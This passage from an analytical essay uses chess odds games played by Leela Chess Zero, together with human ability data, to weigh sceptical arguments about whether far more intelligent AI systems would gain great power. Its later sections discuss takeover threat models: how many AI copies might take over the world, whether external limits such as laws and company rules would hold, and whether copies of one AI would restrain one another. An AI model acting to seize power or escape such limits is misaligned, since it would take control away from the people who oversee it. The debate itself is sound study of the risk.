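Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a fixed yearly rise in ratings need not mean diminishing returns, even though computing power was multiplying. Each year's rise of 58 points multiplied the odds of beating a given opponent by 1.4, so by that measure the programs improved by about 40 per cent a year. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributed 30 to 50 per cent of chess programs' progress to computing power and the rest to better software. That estimate came from one person's experiment with fast games, but Yudkowsky had also judged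 that better software mattered more in chess than ten years of better hardware.

### Giving up a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess can also be used to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. In a game at odds, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program built by volunteers, has versions that play at odds on the website Lichess. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, runs them on his home computers.

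The table gives results against strong players. Under "Time", "3 min + 2 s" means each player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Leela starts without | Time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 (January 2025) | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster (2024, unofficial) | 15–3 |
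| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster (January 2025) | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster (mid-2025) | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 (November 2025) | 22–9 |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster (March 2026) | 14–20 |
| Queen | 1 min | Players rated over 3000 for such games on Lichess (to January 2025) | 363–83 |

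Kaufman reported the Caruana, Benjamin and one-minute results in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Nakamura had the advantage of moving first in eight of his 14 games. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Nakamura was surprised to lose by so much.

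Xiong's win earned him $300. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that strong players had played more than 400 games at that speed, and nobody else had come out ahead. The project then opened a new challenge at odds of two knights.

Thinking time matters as much as the missing piece. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares games Leela played without a rook at two speeds, using performance ratings, which combine a player's score with the strength of the opponents. Leela's rating was 2909 in games of about three minutes a side against members of the world's top 50, and 2321 in the long games in the table. Leela moved quickly in both, so the gap of about 600 points measures how much better people play with more time to think.

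Kaufman estimates that in long games, Leela playing without a knight would be an even match for a player rated about 2600, and without a rook for one rated about 2400. For two missing knights he suggests about 2000, based on only five long games. He values a knight at three pawns and a rook at four. If two knights are worth six pawns, each extra pawn of handicap lowers the rating of an evenly matched opponent by about 200 points.

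Leela wins these games by keeping the position complicated. It avoids exchanging pieces, because being behind by nine units to eight is less serious than by five to four. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. In the long games, everyone who beat Leela without its rook played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as judged by another chess program, while some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

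Great strength at ordinary chess did not bring this skill. When the volunteers first had the standard program play without some of its pieces, its play got rapidly worse as they removed more, and it sometimes seemed to act as if missing bishops were still there (Leela Chess Zero, *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, 2024). It became much stronger, and able to overcome its lack of pieces, only after volunteers trained versions for particular handicaps.

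Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objects that fast games prove little because people make careless mistakes in them. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that strong players are hard to recruit for them and cheating is harder to detect. Leela won most of the Jerusalem games against players with plenty of time, which partly answers the objection. Those players were far weaker than Nakamura, though many were young and probably better than their ratings.

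### What chess leaves out

An extra rook is enough to win with correct play, so Leela can win a rook down only when its opponent makes mistakes. Against a perfect player, it would lose even with only a knight missing. The size of the handicap it can overcome therefore depends as much on how often people make mistakes as on its own skill.

The rules also forbid people from using their own chess program. A club player with an extra rook and an ordinary program would beat Leela easily. In business or war, the side with more money can often buy the same tools as its cleverer rival, or hire people to make up for its weaknesses. It can also refuse to compete on its rival's terms. A rich company can reinvest its profits to pull further ahead, but a player can't use an extra rook to earn more rooks. For these reasons, chess probably exaggerates how far skill can replace resources.

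But chess also limits how the stronger player can use its skill. Leela cannot invent a new piece, win over one of its opponent's knights or persuade the opponent to resign. Outside the game, a more intelligent person or machine could look for new technology, allies or a different contest, and could hide its plans.

Chess players can see the whole board, so in principle they could find the best move by thought alone. But a company planning a new product does not know what its customers will want or what its competitors are preparing, and finding out takes time, as it does for drug developers.

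## Whether the findings about humans carry over to AI

Several writers have argued, from the human record or from the history of technology, that very intelligent AI systems would be less powerful than many people fear. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) makes this argument most fully ("x-risk" here means the risk that AI destroys humanity). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), doubts that AI systems will quickly improve themselves until they far surpass people. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that circumstances, more than intelligence, limit what very clever people achieve.

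Together their reasons suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Among people, intelligence is only a modest advantage, and the most intelligent people are not in charge.
2. Each further gain in intelligence adds less than the one before.
3. The same pattern continues far beyond the human range.
4. Money, allies, trust and slow experiments would limit an AI system as they limit people.

The conclusion is that AI systems far more intelligent than any human would gain much less from their intelligence than people fear. None of these writers defends every step. Grace presents her points as gaps in the case for alarm, and still considers the risk a reasonable concern. Thorstad focuses mainly on how fast AI could improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor on what happens when people use it.

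### Is intelligence only a modest advantage?

Grace points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than other people, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them.

These examples vary in strength. An average pay gap does not show how much intelligence changes the odds of unusual success. Under the normal model, with Strenze's best correlation for income (.23), people with an IQ of 130 earn only about half an SD more than average, but they are about three times as likely as people of average IQ to reach the top 1 per cent. Mensa's members share a test score and a wish to join a club, so its lack of influence is weak evidence about intelligent people who want power.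 The elephant example is also weak, because elephants have no reason to try to rule gnats.

Grace also notes that actors, comedians and songwriters often get rich by displaying their cleverness, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions, seldom do. She says this may only reflect which fields have winner-takes-all markets. Cheap copying raises the pay of star performers, as Rosen's model predicts. Discoveries also benefit many people who never pay the discoverer, so a scientist's income understates what their intelligence achieved.

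### Does each gain add less than the last?

The human evidence for diminishing returns is weak. The relationship between ability and earnings flattens among top earners in Sweden but not in Finland or Norway, and most studies that include many very able people find that achievement keeps rising with ability.

Another reason Thorstad expects diminishing returns is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new medicines approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold, doubling it about every ten years.

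Thorstad stresses that this difficulty comes from the problems, so machines would face it too. But intelligence may become more valuable as problems get harder, since performance on the hardest Olympiad problems best predicted later mathematical research. Developers could also increase the supply of AI researchers much faster than one doubling per decade, as long as they can pay for the computing power.

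Thorstad also cites a survey of computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. In chess and Go this is partly because the Elo scale used to measure performance is logarithmic. Weather prediction supports Thorstad's argument better, because small measurement errors grow until the forecast is no longer useful, and Grace doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

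### What human data can predict about minds beyond the human range

Even perfect human data would cover only a short stretch of the ability scale. In the table, x is ability and y is the average outcome, both in standard deviations from the human average. The table compares three curves that start with the same slope. One is a straight line, one flattens and never exceeds 1.6, and one gets steeper.

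| Ability | Straight: 0.4x | Flattening: 1.6·tanh(x/4) | Steepening: 4·sinh(x/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| +2 SD | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| +4 SD | 1.60 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| +10 SD | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| +20 SD | 8.0 | 1.6 | 14.5 |

At +2 SD, or IQ 130, the flattening curve is 0.06 SD below the straight line. People's outcomes vary so much that researchers would need about 900 people at that level to tell the two apart, and more than 100,000 to tell the steepening curve from the straight line. At +20 SD, the straight line is five times as high as the flattening curve, and the steepening curve is nearly twice as high as the straight line. Anyone who expects very intelligent machines to gain little is assuming something like the flattening curve, and researchers cannot tell from data on ordinary people whether that is right.

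The figure "+20 SD" has no settled meaning either. An SD describes how much people differ from one another, and test makers assign IQs by rank. On a bell curve, about one person in 10⁸⁸ would be at +20 SD or above, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level. A score of +20 SD also would not mean twice as much intelligence as +10 SD, just as the winner of a race among a million runners is not ten times as fast as the winner of a race among a hundred thousand.

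Using a physical scale such as brain size does not solve the problem. If one SD of human brain size is about 10 per cent, a chimpanzee's brain, a third the size of ours, is between 11 and 12 SDs below the human average on a logarithmic scale. Brain size and IQ have a correlation of 0.3 among people, so extending a straight line through the human data would give the chimpanzee an IQ just under 50. The extrapolation fails because many people with that IQ can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do.

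Thorstad makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who expects rising intelligence to bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, whose slightly greater design ability made the difference between a computer and nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much less capable of designing such a machine, and that one early point on a curve cannot show where the curve goes later. The second reply also counts against sceptics who infer from a plateau in humans that machines will plateau too.

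### Are people nearly identical?

Yudkowsky has long argued that we wrongly treat the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees, the two men would be almost indistinguishable. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, uses the same picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). If they are right, studies of human careers compare nearly identical minds, and their modest results are weak evidence about the effects of much larger differences. Similarly, fast runners seldom become rich or powerful, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that railways would change little.

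Grace doubts that people are so alike. In chess, she estimates that about 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst, while the gap between amateur play and random moves could be anything from 400 to 2,800 points. These estimates come partly from guesses on a question-and-answer website, but chess programs took decades to get from beginner to champion, which also suggests a wide human range. The range is narrower in some other tasks, and nobody has measured it for running a company or planning a war, the skills that matter most to the argument.

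In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity, that more of it may not always bring more power, and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But they deny that AI will happen to stall near the human level. Nothing in the human evidence suggests a limit there, though particular tasks could still have low limits.

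### How much room there is above human performance

Grace calls the room to do better than people at a task "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays it perfectly. Fork design has little, because she guesses that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. She expects plenty of headroom where people use clumsy methods, where faster thinking means faster results, or where the aim is to beat an opponent.

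Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for forecasting, so there is no reason to think that people are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that a good team with simple software can already extract nearly all the useful information from the evidence.

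Headroom can be small when we measure accuracy but large when people compete for money. Suppose that on all available evidence an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and a good one says 60. On the usual measure, the average squared error, the perfect forecaster scores 0.21 and the good one 0.22. But if the perfect forecaster can bet at the good one's odds, she makes an average profit of 17 per cent per bet.

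*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already wrong or soon to be. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the reply on persuasion, although the sums were tiny.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more general reason to expect limits. So many things interact in the real world that no computer could work through every possible outcome. If each step of a plan offers ten options, a machine that can check a million times as many plans can look only six steps further ahead. But people can't check every possibility either. They plan by ignoring most of them, and Heylighen himself says that language models learn from human writing how to focus on what is relevant. The argument rules out a perfect planner but leaves open how much better than people a planner could be.

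### One genius or many copies

Grace's strongest objection, like Henrich's account of human success, rests on shared knowledge. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Someone twice as clever as everyone else earns a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but does not get technology that is twice as good.

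The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. Grace points out that it took that long even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, working on it. She concludes that we should not expect a system somewhat more intelligent than a person to match what a whole society does.

This is convincing for one system, but developers can run many. Suppose the project took 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years. An AI system that was as able as an average worker, but thought ten times as fast and never stopped, would do about 42 times as much work in a year as a person working 40 hours a week. Ten thousand copies would finish in under nine months if the work consisted only of thinking and they could divide it perfectly. But most of the project's workers built or ran factories, and faster thinking would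 not have replaced that labour. Grace agrees that the total amount of AI thinking matters more than the intelligence of one system. She thinks that AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

### What national test scores suggest

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that average ability matters much more to a country than individual ability does to a person. By his estimates, each extra IQ point is associated with about 1 per cent higher pay for an individual but about 6 per cent higher income per head for a country. Over 15 points, the differences compound to about 16 per cent and 140 per cent.

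Jones suggests that people with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more and support policies that help the economy grow. They can also do delicate work in which one person's mistake ruins everybody's effort. Much of the benefit goes to other people, so a study that compares individuals within one country will miss it. If he is right, the careers of clever individuals understate what a large number of clever AI systems could do.

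His evidence is open to serious dispute. Many studies of this kind use national averages that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen compiled, often from small or unrepresentative samples. They put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but a 2010 review by Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues put it at about 82. Scores on international school tests come from better samples and also correlate with national income, but richer countries can afford better schools, food and health care, which raise scores. The difference in income between North and South Korea, which were one country until 1945, also shows how much institutions matter. The sixfold figure therefore probably overstates what ability itself contributes.

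Even if Jones is right, his result concerns wealth more than control. Benefits that spill over to everyone also reach competitors. Grace expects that people will sell most of the work AI systems do and that the systems' owners will keep the money, so society could become much richer without any AI system becoming powerful.

### Would the same outside limits apply?

Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence into capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning how much it can change the world. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them using this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay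 are obvious.

Grace points out that AI systems lack legal rights and trust, and will also compete with people who have AI tools of their own. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries but won't make better decisions about a mortgage, because anyone can use a calculator for those. One of her readers replied that two AI systems working together would still beat a person working with one, because the person would slow the work down.

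Another comparison is with corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, and which people mostly keep under control. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police. Thousands of copies of one AI system might not restrain one another in the same way.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that self-improvement cannot overcome obstacles outside the system.

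The two sides are partly talking about different obstacles. No amount of intelligence can make cells grow instantly, but laws, company rules and distrust last only as long as people maintain them, and competition may push people to relax them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Since people have to maintain limits such as laws and company rules, the existence of those limits is not a reason to stop worrying about whether they will hold.

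### What bottlenecks do to the returns

The best-supported part of the sceptical case doesn't depend on human careers. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. The table shows how much faster a project gets when AI speeds up only the thinking.

| Share of the project's time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
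|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When thinking takes up half of a task's time, almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. These diminishing returns may already be limiting the gains in software. Grace likewise expects science to speed up most where thinking was the main obstacle, and not in medicine.

Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed slow experiments, missing data, unpredictable systems, human institutions and the laws of physics as limits on the "marginal returns to intelligence" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He still thought that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about tenfold, which is the same as the limit in Thorstad's example. Amodei has an interest in a high estimate because his company sells AI, but bottlenecks alone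 do not rule his estimate out.

The disagreement is over how much of the work the slow steps take up, and whether intelligence can shorten them. Amodei expects AI to find more ways around these obstacles over time. Thorstad would reply that anyone who predicts very fast progress has to show that every important bottleneck will be overcome, because one that remains is enough to slow the whole process.

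Bottlenecks also limit competitors equally. If two companies must each wait eight years for trials, both make slow progress, but the one that picks better drugs still wins. Slow steps are therefore better evidence that AI will take time to change the world than that a very capable system would have little advantage over people. The delay would still be valuable. As Thorstad notes, Bostrom accepts that a slower rise would give other projects more time to compete and humanity more time to learn and react.
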